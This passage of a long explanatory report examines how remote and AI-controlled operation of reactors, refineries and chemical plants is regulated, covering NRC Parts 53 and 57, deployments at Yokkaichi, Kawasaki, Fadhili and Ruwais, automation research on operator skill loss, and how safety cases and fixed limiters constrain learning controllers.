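Those instruments failed at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri, on 14 December 2005. Pumps were refilling the mountaintop reservoir under remote control from another of the owner's plants. The sensors that measured the water level had come loose from their supports and read too low, so the pumps kept running. The backup sensors that should have stopped them were mounted too high to detect the overflow in time. Water poured over the wall until it gave way, and about a billion gallons rushed down the mountain. The flood swept away the house of a state park superintendent, whose family of five survived.

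The accident is better evidence for independent sensors and prompt repairs than for a permanent crew. Anyone standing beside the reservoir could have seen that it was too full, but even a staffed plant might have had nobody there at about five o'clock on a winter morning. Staff had also known for weeks that the supports were loose.

Under American workplace rules for power generation, the fifth power, to authorise work, stays largely on the site even when a turbine is controlled remotely. A technician working inside the turbine isolates it and fixes a personal lock to the switch or valve that could start it, and normally only that technician may remove the lock. The rules make an exception where the isolating switches are in a central location under a system operator's exclusive control. That operator then places and removes the locks on the technician's behalf, and the employer must provide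 protection equal to a personal lock.

Access can be harder to manage in an emergency. In April 2019 a battery storage plant in Surprise, Arizona, overheated and filled its building with flammable gas. Disconnecting a battery does not remove gas that has already collected, and the firefighters had no way to measure the gas from a safe distance. They opened the door about three hours after the trouble began, and the gas exploded, seriously injuring four of them.

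### What a crew costs

Reactors have kept their crews much longer. The American rules described earlier still require two licensed people in the control room of a conventional reactor. At a large plant this hardly affects the price of electricity. One post filled day and night takes about five people, so two posts take ten. If each person costs the company $200,000 a year, a 1,200-megawatt reactor running all year pays:

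2,000,000 ÷ (1,200 × 8,760) = $0.19 per megawatt-hour

For a 5-megawatt reactor, the same ten people cost:

2,000,000 ÷ (5 × 8,760) = about $46 per megawatt-hour

That is roughly equal to the wholesale price of electricity in much of the United States. A mine or Arctic town that burns diesel pays far more for its power and might be able to afford the crew. But a company that hopes to sell hundreds of small reactors would much prefer to have one crew watch ten of them, which would cut the cost to less than $5.

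### Part 53 and the five tests

Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write rules that could suit any type of reactor. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reported that the agency finished these rules, known as Part 53, more than a year ahead of its deadline. They took effect on 29 April 2026, and companies may choose them instead of the older rules.

It divides plants into two classes. An "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" needs people to help control an accident, so its operators still need personal licences. A "self-reliant-mitigation facility" does not. To qualify as self-reliant, a design has to pass five tests, which eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* (2026) sets out:

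1. The plant meets its safety criteria without human action to limit an accident.
2. The risk assessment reaches the same result.
3. The company's analysis of who or what performs each safety function relies on no human action.
4. The plant's response to an accident depends only on features that credible human errors cannot disable, and does not credibly need anyone to operate equipment by hand if something fails.
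5. No important human action is needed as an extra layer of defence.

The fourth test is the most demanding. A design would fail it if operators could turn off the emergency cooling, as the crew at Three Mile Island did, no matter how well the design worked when left alone.

Operators at a self-reliant plant hold a general licence, which the rule grants without an individual application to anyone employed in a position that may involve working the controls. The company trains and examines them under programmes that the NRC has approved, and sends the agency their names once a year. The NRC can suspend the general licence for an individual who breaks the rules. Because a general licence comes with the job, it gives an operator less independence from the employer than a personal licence does, although operators at a self-reliant plant should seldom need that independence.

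### Who can shut the reactor down

eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), which reprints Part 53, requires every design to let licensed operators start a shutdown immediately "from their location". At a self-reliant plant they must also receive its operating data and be able to send operations and maintenance staff promptly. The staffing plan has to provide enough operators to monitor the reactor continually, with somebody responsible for it at all times.

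Part 53's sections on operators set no minimum number of operators and do not require an on-site control room. They allow remote operation mainly by having no rule against it, although PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* describes it as an option that Part 53 explicitly includes. A company still needs the NRC to approve its staffing plan, which must also cover support such as security, fire brigades and emergency response.

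Some jobs do require a licensed person to be present. For example, a licensed person must directly supervise any change to the reactor core, such as loading fuel, and may have no other duties at the time. Designs that refuel while running are exempt from this rule.

The same sections contain no separate rule for a broken communications link, so the answer has to be inferred from the other requirements. To qualify, the reactor must remain safe without its operator. But while the link is down, an operator in another city can neither monitor the reactor nor shut it down. An applicant would presumably have to offer a second, independent link, an automatic shutdown when the signal is lost, or a person close enough to take over. Automatic shutdown looks simplest, but a town that relies on the reactor for heat might not want it to stop in winter every time the link fails.

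Distance may have less effect on the quality of the information. Part 53 calls for direct indication of whether relief valves are open and automatic display of any bypassed safety system. An operator hundreds of kilometres away could therefore know whether a relief valve was open, which the crew at Three Mile Island did not know because a panel light misled them.

### The Part 57 proposal

On 1 May 2026 the NRC proposed a further set of rules, Part 57, for microreactors and other reactors with similarly low risks. Some of these reactors would arrive in a few transportable containers and need little construction. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists licensing in 6 to 12 months and support for autonomous operation among the proposal's main features. Beveridge & Diamond, another law firm, reports in *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* that the NRC also asked for comments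 on remote and autonomous operation.

A presidential order of May 2025 gave the NRC until 23 November 2026 to issue the final version of Part 57, which was apparently still a proposal in late October. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test Data* (2026), a repost of an agency announcement dated 22 October, calls a different rule the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under that order.

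The explanatory text in NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) again divides plants into two classes, but with a simpler test. A plant is "operator-independent" if it needs no operator action to keep radiation doses within a set limit. The explanation of this test does not mention operators who make things worse, a danger the text addresses separately by requiring careful design of any workplace where a credible mistake could push doses over the limit. A reactor that is safe when left alone but not when mishandled could therefore apparently count as operator-independent under Part 57, though it would fail the fourth test in Part 53.

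Operators would have to be able to start a manual shutdown immediately, and the company would need the NRC's approval for its staffing plan and any later change to it. The NRC would inspect the training programme but not approve it in advance. It would not require medical examinations for generally licensed operators, because it does not expect them to perform any safety function. It also expects that operators at some plants may go very long periods without needing to work the controls by hand. They might then be badly out of practice, so the company would need a programme to maintain these skills.

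| | Conventional US rules | Part 53, self-reliant plant | Part 57 proposal, operator-independent plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may work the controls? | People with personal NRC licences | Employees under a general licence | Employees under a general licence |
| Who examines them? | The NRC | The company, under an approved programme | The company, under an approved programme |
| Where must they be? | One at the controls and a senior operator in the control room | Anywhere that allows continual monitoring and immediate shutdown | Wherever the approved staffing plan allows |
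| May the grid's signals change the output automatically? | No | Yes, with a safeguard that can refuse | Yes, with a safeguard that can refuse |

The proposal also mentions facilities "without personnel on site" in a passage about counting nuclear fuel. Some microreactors would use uranium enriched well beyond the level in ordinary reactor fuel. If nobody works at the site, the company would have to check at least every six months, instead of every twelve, that none of this fuel is missing.

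### Who refuses the grid's demands

In load following, a plant changes its output automatically in response to outside signals. The NRC's older rules do not permit this at reactors. A grid operator can ask for less power, but a licensed operator has to make the change.

Part 53 allows load following if any one of three safeguards can immediately refuse a demand that might endanger the plant: a licensed operator, an automated control system, or an automatic protection system that acts earlier than the reactor's main protection. Part 57 would follow the same approach.

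NERC's safety exception and the reactor rules therefore protect against the same danger in different ways. At a conventional station, a person compares the grid's instruction with the state of the plant, whereas at a load-following reactor, software could do this with no person involved in issuing or refusing the instruction. Automating the comparison is probably an improvement for limits that engineers can write down, such as a maximum rate of temperature change. It would not help with a danger that no sensor measures, and the grid operator would learn little about the problem from an automated refusal unless somebody had designed it to include an explanation.

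If the same control system follows grid demands and rejects unsafe ones, a single fault could cause both functions to fail. The pressure vessel whose control system responded to its own alarm had the same weakness. The main protection system should still shut the reactor down, but the company would have given up one layer of defence. A separate protection system with tighter limits avoids most of this problem.

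### The case for leaving a reactor alone

Passive safety is the main argument for removing operators from the site. A passively safe reactor relies on physical effects such as gravity, convection and the expansion of hot materials, rather than on pumps or people. In many designs the nuclear reaction slows down as the fuel gets hotter. The remaining problem is decay heat, which the fuel keeps producing after the reaction stops.

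Decay heat falls from about 6% of full power to about 1% after an hour and less than 0.5% after a day. A large reactor that produces 3,400 megawatts of heat still has to lose this much after an hour:

3,400 × 0.01 = 34 megawatts

A microreactor with a 5-megawatt electrical output might produce 15 megawatts of heat. Its remaining heat load would be 0.15 megawatts, which air flowing past the outside of the vessel may be able to carry away. The Federal Register's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) gives similar reasons for more flexible emergency planning. Accidents at small reactors should develop more slowly, and radioactive releases should be relatively small and slow.

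Experiments have shown that some reactors can withstand a loss of cooling. In April 1986 engineers at a sodium-cooled test reactor in Idaho stopped the main coolant pumps at full power, with the normal automatic shutdown disabled. The reactor's temperature rose, the nuclear reaction died away and the fuel was undamaged. In 2023 a Chinese team cut off the cooling to each of two gas-cooled reactors at Shidao Bay, and their decay heat dissipated naturally.

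If a reactor behaves like this, the operator's power to stop it matters much less, because no urgent decision is left to make. Removing operators may even improve safety by preventing mistakes like the one at Three Mile Island.

### What passive safety leaves out

The NRC can test a design only against accidents that somebody has thought to analyse. If the analysis of a new reactor neglects some kind of accident, as regulators neglected small leaks before Three Mile Island, the classification that allows its operators to leave the site will have the same gap. The NRC partly concedes this in its explanation of Part 57. It says that generally licensed operators should have no role in safety, but it would still let them approve emergency departures from the licence because nobody can predict every situation.

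Operating experience would narrow the gap, but there is little of it. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Top US Nuclear Regulator Is Rewriting Its Rules For New Era* notes that no commercial microreactor was running anywhere in spring 2026. Later that year, NRC (2026) announced its first construction permit in nearly 60 years for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. The experiments in Idaho and at Shidao Bay tested particular reactors in good condition, with staff at hand. They provide less evidence about how a different design would perform after ten years in the desert with sand in its air ducts.

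The October rule lets companies use results from reactors built for government demonstration programmes, but they must identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. These results will be useful, but a demonstration with engineers on the site would not show how the reactor behaves without them. A company could follow the waterworks policy and run its first commercial unit with a full crew for a trial period, with the crew recording every time somebody had to step in.

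The five tests cover credible human errors but not deliberate attack, so security is a separate problem. Other regulations cover sabotage and theft, and a sealed, buried reactor may be a difficult target. But an unattended reactor at a remote mine could be hours from the nearest police station. Alarms and cameras would presumably detect an intruder long before the next six-monthly fuel count, but the company would still need someone to respond. A few guards might protect the reactor better than a control-room crew, since reactor operators are not trained to fight off attackers.

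People may also have to visit urgently for ordinary reasons, such as a fire in a neighbouring building or an injured contractor. If no employee is there, a local fire chief may have to take charge without knowing which doors are safe to open, as happened in Arizona. Part 53 requires the company to shut a plant down after an earthquake stronger than a set level. Before restarting the plant, the company must show the NRC that the equipment needed for safety is undamaged or has been repaired. Sensors can provide some of that evidence, but somebody will usually have to inspect the equipment in person.

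Passive safety thus weakens the case for a local power to stop the reactor, but affects the case for the other four powers much less. A technician who opens a panel on an unattended microreactor still needs to know that it is isolated. An engineer who changes a temperature limit can undermine the analysis showing that the plant is self-reliant. Under Part 53, the company must ensure that the design meets the five tests for as long as it relies on them, so control over changes may matter more than who operates the plant.

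### Britain and Canada

Britain has no equivalent of the two American classes and may not need one, because its site licence conditions do not fix the number of operators in a control room. A company that wanted to run a reactor from elsewhere would have to justify this in its safety case. Under another condition, which covers organisational changes, it would also have to show that it still had enough competent staff. ONR has explored uses of AI with companies in a regulatory "sandbox", but it could still refuse such a proposal.

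The British approach is more flexible than Part 53 but less predictable. A company can make any argument, but may not learn until late in the process whether ONR finds it convincing. Under Part 53, a company knows the five tests before it finishes its design.

Canadian law more strongly favours having people on the site. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission individually certifies key control-room staff at power reactors. Its general regulations also require companies to ensure "the presence of a sufficient number of qualified workers". The natural reading is that these workers must be on the site, though a lawyer could argue that people at a remote centre count as present.

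Yet Canada also has one of the best precedents for leaving a reactor unattended. It has allowed the Slowpoke-2, a small research reactor at several universities, to run for hours with nobody beside it, under remote monitoring. The reactor sits in a pool of water, and its reaction slows by itself if it overheats. But it produces about 20 kilowatts of heat, and the 15-megawatt microreactor in the earlier example would produce 750 times as much.

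## AI takes control in refineries and chemical plants, 2022 to 2026

Oil and chemical companies are using AI to make small, routine valve adjustments. Conventional software has made most of these adjustments for decades, but operators still made the rest by hand because the software couldn't handle them. Learning controllers are now taking over some of that manual work.

### Two valves at Yokkaichi

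The best-documented case is at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which JSR owned until April 2022 and ENEOS Materials owns now. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The liquid in the column has to stay close to a set level or the quality suffers. The column runs partly on waste heat and partly on steam, which costs money. Rain or snow can suddenly cool the air and upset the column's heat balance.

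The plant's ordinary controls could not handle all this at once, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. That figure comes from a 2026 Control Global article, *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa, the Japanese company that supplied the AI, sponsored the article.

Yokogawa proposed reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually learns which actions score well. The designers decide what earns points. In an invented example, the software loses 1 point for every percent that the level strays from its target and 2 points for every tonne of steam:

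Level 1% off target, 5 tonnes of steam: −1 − 10 = −11

Level 3% off target, 3 tonnes of steam: −3 − 6 = −9

This controller would learn to let the level vary to save steam, whether or not an experienced operator would approve. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the method with Yokogawa, called the design of the score "the key to reinforcement learning" in Yokogawa (2023).

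The two companies moved from software to live plant in stages, which Yokogawa (2022) and Control Global describe:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the column, and the controller learned by trial and error there, where its mistakes could hurt nobody.
2. The engineers checked its choices against past data, including what it would have done when problems occurred, and then against live data. They asked veteran operators whether its instructions made sense. If its behaviour was hard to explain, it went back for more training.
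3. For six months operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted.
4. On 17 January 2022 it began to move the two valves itself. It ran for 35 days, or 840 hours, without a manual takeover or any product that failed its specification.

Operators working by hand would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in those 840 hours. The run therefore gave the controller plenty of routine work, but it was very short compared with the time between serious failures.

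Fixed rules set by people limited what the controller could do with the valves. The alarms, the emergency shutdown system and the interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, stayed in service. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". On that description, the controller adjusted the valves as an operator would but held none of the five powers.

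### Phone calls about the off switch

Operators could stop the AI and go back to the ordinary control system. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalled getting several calls during the 35 days from operators asking if it was OK to do so. They were nervous because the AI moved the valves in ways they had not thought of.

The operators had an off switch, but at least some of them thought they needed permission to use it. That probably did no harm at Yokkaichi, where people had been content to adjust the valves every 15 minutes. It would matter a great deal on column C-1 in Malaysia, where the board operator has two minutes to act. The managers of the Claymore and Tartan platforms also had the power to shut down on the night Piper Alpha burned, but they waited for instructions.

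When an operator stops the AI, the plant keeps running, and the operator has to take back control of the column, a job that needs attention every 15 minutes. An operator who is already busy therefore has a reason to leave the AI on, even while doubting it.

### What the 40% measures

The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and continued for almost a year, while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years, and Sakura reported no problems with the model.

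Yokogawa's two accounts of that first year are hard to reconcile. In 2023 the company said that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. It later said that a new, more stable version took over in April 2022, after the shutdown. The accounts may refer to different shutdowns or different degrees of change. Anyone relying on the four-year record would need to know which version of the controller produced it.

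The companies report that the AI cut steam use by 40% compared with manual control, counting only the steam that operators had used to maintain the column's liquid level. If that were 5% of all the steam on the site, the site would save 2%. The comparison does not include the best conventional controller that could be built, although the plant's engineers had tried and failed to automate the valves. The saving is still large, and the product kept meeting its specification.

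### From two valves to thirteen

Refineries have used AI control on a larger scale. ENEOS Corporation, the parent of ENEOS Materials, worked with the Tokyo company Preferred Networks on a separate system at its Kawasaki refinery. The partners first ran it for two days on a unit that extracts butadiene, as they announced in Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021). Preferred Networks (2023) later announced that the AI began operating the unit continuously in January 2023, adjusting nine valves at once.

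A year later the partners put AI in charge of a crude distillation unit, which performs the first main separation of crude oil in a refinery. ENEOS (2024) reported that the AI monitors 24 key factors, draws on as many as 930 sensors and moves 13 valves. It also controls the unit during a change from one crude oil to another, which disturbs conditions throughout. ENEOS described operation as steadier and more efficient than under manual control but gave no figures. An operator who disagrees with how the AI is moving two valves can probably work out which one to take back, but when 13 move together, the only practical override may be to switch the AI off entirely.

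Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia also uses Yokogawa's method. Several coordinated AI agents control acid gas removal, in which a liquid called an amine absorbs carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. Hydrogen sulphide can kill within minutes at high concentrations. Yokogawa (2025) reported that the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed far less manual intervention, but a detailed evaluation was still under way.

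MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (2026), an admiring late-November article about Aramco, describes agents that act autonomously within guardrails, including a human "in the loop". That phrase could mean a person who approves each action, in which case the control is not autonomous in the sense used here, or a person who watches and can object.

### Agents for the control room

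Honeywell, an American supplier of control systems, has concentrated on software that monitors a unit for signs of trouble and warns the operator before the ordinary alarm sounds. In a pilot at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, the software forecast five events on a delayed coker, a unit that turns the heaviest oil into lighter products and solid coke. Honeywell (2025) reported that the warnings came an average of 12 minutes before an alarm and that the operators decided what to do.

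Five correct forecasts are hard to interpret without the number of wrong ones. Operators would take the next warning seriously if the software had also given five false ones, but they would soon ignore its warnings if it had given five hundred. Honeywell's announcement includes neither the false warnings nor the events the software missed.

At Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, the software may act as well as warn. Borouge announced in January 2026 that it had completed a proof of concept in a live plant. It listed potential gains, such as 20% less downtime, in *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026). In June Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, whose agents make some decisions themselves and act for the operator to resolve abnormal conditions. Honeywell planned to start selling it within months, while Borouge was still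 working to demonstrate the concept further.

Honeywell also reported that the platform made predictions an average of 5 to 10 minutes before alarms in "multiple pilots" that it did not name. On C-1, a warning five minutes before the alarm would give the board operator about seven minutes instead of two, provided the software recognised the loss of cooling within two minutes of its start. But an agent that works through the plant's control system cannot count as an independent safeguard when that system fails.

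AI control appeals to companies partly because each operator can look after more. Honeywell wrote about increasing "the operator's scope of responsibilities" and helping less experienced people run plants as veterans do. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* (2025), the aim is to give staff two years into their careers the insight of someone with twenty years' experience.

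Average workload is a poor guide to how many units one operator can safely run. Suppose that, with AI handling the rest, each unit needs an operator's full attention for one hour in every hundred, at random. An operator with two units would have both needing attention at once for about an hour a year. With six units, two or more would need attention at once for about 13 hours a year. A power cut or a loss of cooling water makes this much worse because it can upset all six together. At Texas City, one operator was running three units on the morning of the explosion.

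| | Yokkaichi column | Kawasaki crude unit | Fadhili gas plant | Borouge, Ruwais |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Moves two valves | Moves 13 valves | Controls acid gas removal | Predicts abnormal conditions and acts on some |
| Stage reached | Routine use | Regular operation | In service, with an evaluation under way in October 2025 | Proof of concept |
| Reported benefit | 40% less steam than manual control | Steadier and more efficient than manual control | 10% to 15% less amine and steam | Potential gains only |
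| Published on overrides | Operators can stop it | Nothing in the announcements | Fewer manual interventions, but no count | Nothing in the announcements |

Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials have been more open than most, but they have not published how often operators stopped the AI after the first 35 days, or how often they had to correct something it did. Honeywell's and Borouge's announcements omit more basic facts: whether an agent may cut the feed to a unit or silence an alarm, whether the operator can veto an action before it happens, and who is responsible if an action turns out badly. The phrase "on behalf of the operator" suggests that the operator is responsible, which seems harsh if the agent acted before the operator had noticed anything wrong.

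### The British survey

Announcements by suppliers and their customers are a biased sample, because companies rarely publicise controllers they have switched off. The British regulator, HSE, has tried to get a broader view. In *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*, Chambers, Anderson and colleagues (2025) gathered 247 uses of AI from HSE's own staff and from an anonymous online survey in late 2024. They classed 21.0% of these, or about 52, as control of plant or equipment.

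The category includes driverless vehicles, warehouse robots and drones, and construction, transport and manufacturing were heavily represented in it. Most respondents volunteered through LinkedIn, and Chambers and colleagues say the sample is not statistically representative. The survey therefore does not show that AI controls a fifth of British plants, or that a fifth of industrial AI controls plants. Software sorted the answers, and its labels matched the researchers' on about 84% of a sample of 100. A third of all uses fell under "other".

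The individual examples are more useful than the percentages. One use of AI in process plants was to set fill-level limits "dynamically" and watch for overpressure. Software that moves a fill limit uses the fourth power, to change operating limits, which the Yokkaichi controller did not have. Another system warned workers against operating pipelines that were under maintenance, which supports the fifth power. Respondents worried that people would rely too much on AI and lose their skills. The safeguard they usually described was human oversight, which will weaken as AI is used more if they are right about the loss of skills.

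### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate. The operator must then watch the machine and take over when it fails, and she thought people would be bad at both tasks.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, and skill fades without use. Experienced operators bring a process to a new setting smoothly, while inexperienced ones overshoot and make it swing back and forth. Bainbridge argued that experienced operators become inexperienced after spending enough time watching a machine. They are also likely to have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

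An operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has two minutes to take over from a machine cannot do this.

Watching is no easier, as experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Alarms can replace this constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

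Automatic control can also hide a fault. Suppose a column starts to leak. The controller gradually closes the outlet valve to hold the liquid level steady, so the level on the screen looks normal until the valve is fully shut and the controller has nothing left to adjust. Ordinary controllers do this too, but one that coordinates thirteen valves has more ways to compensate and may hide the fault for longer.

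Her last objection applies closely to Yokkaichi. If a company installs a computer because it decides better than people do, people cannot easily tell when it decides badly. She called monitoring such a computer "an impossible task". The staff at Yokkaichi say that a human cannot operate both valves at once and that the AI makes moves nobody would think of. These are good reasons to use it, but they also mean an operator who sees a strange move can't tell whether it is clever or wrong.

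If something went wrong, the team planned to stop the AI and return to normal operation, which for these two valves meant experienced operators adjusting them by hand about 35,000 times a year. Those operators were still in practice in 2022, but by now some operators on the column may never have done the job for a whole shift. Bainbridge feared that automation in the plants of her day was likewise "riding on" the skills of former manual operators.

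She also mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. The operators at Yokkaichi, by contrast, phoned first. How readily people override a machine evidently depends on more than having a switch.

### What happened in the simulators

Much of Bainbridge's argument was reasoning from a few studies. In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and others combined the results of 18 experiments that varied how much of a task was automated. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while the machine worked. When the machine failed, people who had been relying on more automation did worse, and they had been less aware of what was going on. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

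Few of those experiments used professional operators in realistic control rooms. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) studied professional crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power station. The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure. Then a valve failed to close, much as one did at Three Mile Island. Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse, and on the researchers' measure they understood the situation better. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

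Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), raised several objections:

- The valve failed, but the computerised procedure did not. The experiment never showed what crews do when their automated helper makes a mistake.
- The researchers tested whether operators knew which readings mattered, and not whether they knew what the readings were.
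- The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt less involved as automation increased.
- Only eight crews took part in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

The first objection is the most damaging, but the study still has some value. Operators working beside a learning controller have to deal with faults in the plant as well as faults in the AI, and the simulator results are mildly reassuring about plant faults. The small number of crews makes those results hard to rely on. Even if heavy automation caused one crew in ten to miss the stuck valve, there would be a 43% chance that all eight caught it.

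One possible remedy is to show operators what the automation is doing and why. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports that this helped when the automation controlled individual components, but not in a third experiment, where the automation carried out the steps of a procedure itself. Honeywell's agents are closer to the automation in the third experiment, so even a good on-screen explanation may not help their operators as much.

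### Lost skill and freed attention

Research in other professions suggests that people may lose thinking skills faster than manual skills. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gradually removed the automation. Most could still fly by hand reasonably well, even with little recent practice. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out what came next and recognising failed instruments. For a board operator, the equivalent would be operating a valve correctly but misjudging why the level is falling.

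Some newer evidence comes from medicine, where Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one growth in 28% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they did so in 22% of the colonoscopies they performed without it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

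There is much less evidence from process plants. In its work for 2026/27, HSE lists ThinkSHARP, a project on how "cognitive offloading", or letting a tool do one's thinking, affects people in major hazard industries. The Yokkaichi controller had been running for about four years when that work year began.

Industry replies that AI frees operators' attention for more important things. An operator who has to adjust two valves every 15 minutes has less time to read trends, talk to maintenance crews or look into an odd smell. Managers at Yokkaichi report a lighter workload, and staff say they have learned from watching the AI. The 18 experiments support the claim about workload, at least while the automation works.

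The argument that AI control improves safety by freeing operators' attention is fair if each operator keeps the same plant to look after. If a company uses that attention to give each operator more units, it cannot also count the freed attention as a safety improvement.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. At Yokkaichi, an hour of manual control in each of the three daily shifts would leave the AI running the valves for 21 hours a day and reduce the steam saving from 40% to about 35%. Each operator would make four rounds of adjustments per shift, enough to stay familiar with how the column responds but not to learn much about emergencies.

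Operators need a simulator to practise for emergencies, and Yokogawa has already built one of this column to train the AI. Operators could use it to practise taking over from a controller that had begun to control the column badly, which they are unlikely to see often on the real column. Bainbridge cautioned that a simulator can't reproduce faults nobody knows about. Because the AI learned on the same simulator, a fault missing from it would be new to both the AI and the operator.

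## Making a safety case for a learning controller, 2019 to 2026

The engineers at Yokkaichi satisfied themselves that their AI could move two valves, but a safety case has to convince people who did not build the controller, such as an inspector or the operators who will work beside it. In 2019 Rob Ashmore, of Britain's defence laboratory, and two researchers at the University of York surveyed the evidence a company could collect at each stage of machine learning. The university, the international standards bodies and British regulators have since worked on methods for making a safety case. These methods are most convincing where safety depends least on the learning controller being right.

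### No specification to test against

Engineers test an ordinary controller against a written specification. If the steam valve must close at 19 bar, a tester raises the pressure to 19 bar and watches the valve. The designers of a learning controller choose a score and either data or a simulator, and training produces the controller's behaviour. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on AI in safety systems that the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reprints, treats the missing specification as a significant problem for testing. A tester can find out what the controller does at 18.7 bar with a cold feed and a sticking valve, but has no specification to check the result against.

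No one can test every situation, either. If a controller reads eight sensors and engineers divide each sensor's range into ten bands, there are 100 million possible combinations. Four years of readings, one a minute, would cover about 2% of them even if no combination ever repeated. Most of the rest will never occur, but some will. A column may have run on hot days and at half its usual feed, but never both at once. TR 5469 warns that simple limits on the inputs are unlikely to detect such gaps, because each reading looks normal on its own.

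Engineers who find a fault in an ordinary program can correct the faulty line and test the code it affects. With a learning controller they usually add examples and retrain it, which may change behaviour that had already passed its tests. Leaving the controller alone is also risky, because condensers get dirty, valves wear and suppliers change the feed, so the plant gradually stops behaving as it did in the training data.

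### What 840 hours can show

A long run without trouble seems to avoid these difficulties. Suppose that a controller fails dangerously at a steady rate of λ times an hour. The chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 ÷ T

The first run at Yokkaichi lasted 840 hours, so by itself it cannot rule out a failure rate of 3 ÷ 840 = 0.0036 an hour, or one failure every 280 hours. Nobody thinks the controller was that unreliable.

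| Time without a dangerous failure | Rate that the record cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 35 days | One every 12 days |
| 6 months | 6 a year |
| 4 years | One every 16 months |
| 34 years | One every 11 years |

The last row is the earlier example of an ordinary control loop, which must run for 300,000 hours (about 34 years) without a failure to show a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 per hour. A single failure in that time would extend the wait to about 54 years.

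Ten identical columns running the same version could collect the hours in three and a half years. Simulation is faster still, and a computer might run 300 cooling failures overnight. If the controller handles all 300 without a mistake, that shows with 95% confidence that it gets fewer than 1 in 100 wrong. But the result applies only to the simulator's cooling failures. TR 5469 states more generally that such statistics hold only if the test data are similar enough to what the system meets in service.

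Retraining weakens the statistical evidence more than anything else. A company that replaces its controller every six months never gets past the second row of the table, unless it can show that each version is similar enough to the last for the earlier operating record to count.

Nobody asks a human operator for 34 years of perfect service, but the operator has a trip and a relief valve as backup.

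### Fixed limits around the controller

A learning controller can get the same treatment. The usual design puts it inside limits that a simpler system enforces:

1. The learning controller proposes a new position for a valve.
2. A small, conventional program, the limiter, checks the proposal against a permitted range and a maximum rate of change. It passes the proposal on, trims it or blocks it.
3. If the learning controller stops, or keeps asking for something outside the limits, ordinary control takes over.
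4. The trip and the relief valves stay in place, with their own sensors.

Engineers can specify and test a limiter in the normal way, and it makes the statistics far more manageable. Three clean years leave open the possibility of one dangerous order a year. If the limiter misses one dangerous order in ten, the rate that reaches the valves is:

1 × 0.1 = 0.1 a year

That is about what engineers assume for an ordinary control loop, so adding the limiter has the same effect as roughly thirty more years of experience. A company can claim at most this tenfold reduction for ordinary control equipment, so to claim more it has to build the limiter as a safety system. Either way, the limiter needs its own computer and preferably its own sensors.

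The limits themselves may be wrong. Suppose that a column takes in 100 cubic metres an hour and lets out the same amount, and that the limiter allows the controller to change either flow by 5%. If the controller raises the inflow and cuts the outflow by 5% at the same time, each change is within its limit, but the column gains 10 cubic metres an hour and fills 5 cubic metres of spare room in half an hour. Liquid built up in a similar way, though much faster, when the tower at Texas City overfilled. The limiter should check the level as well as the valves.

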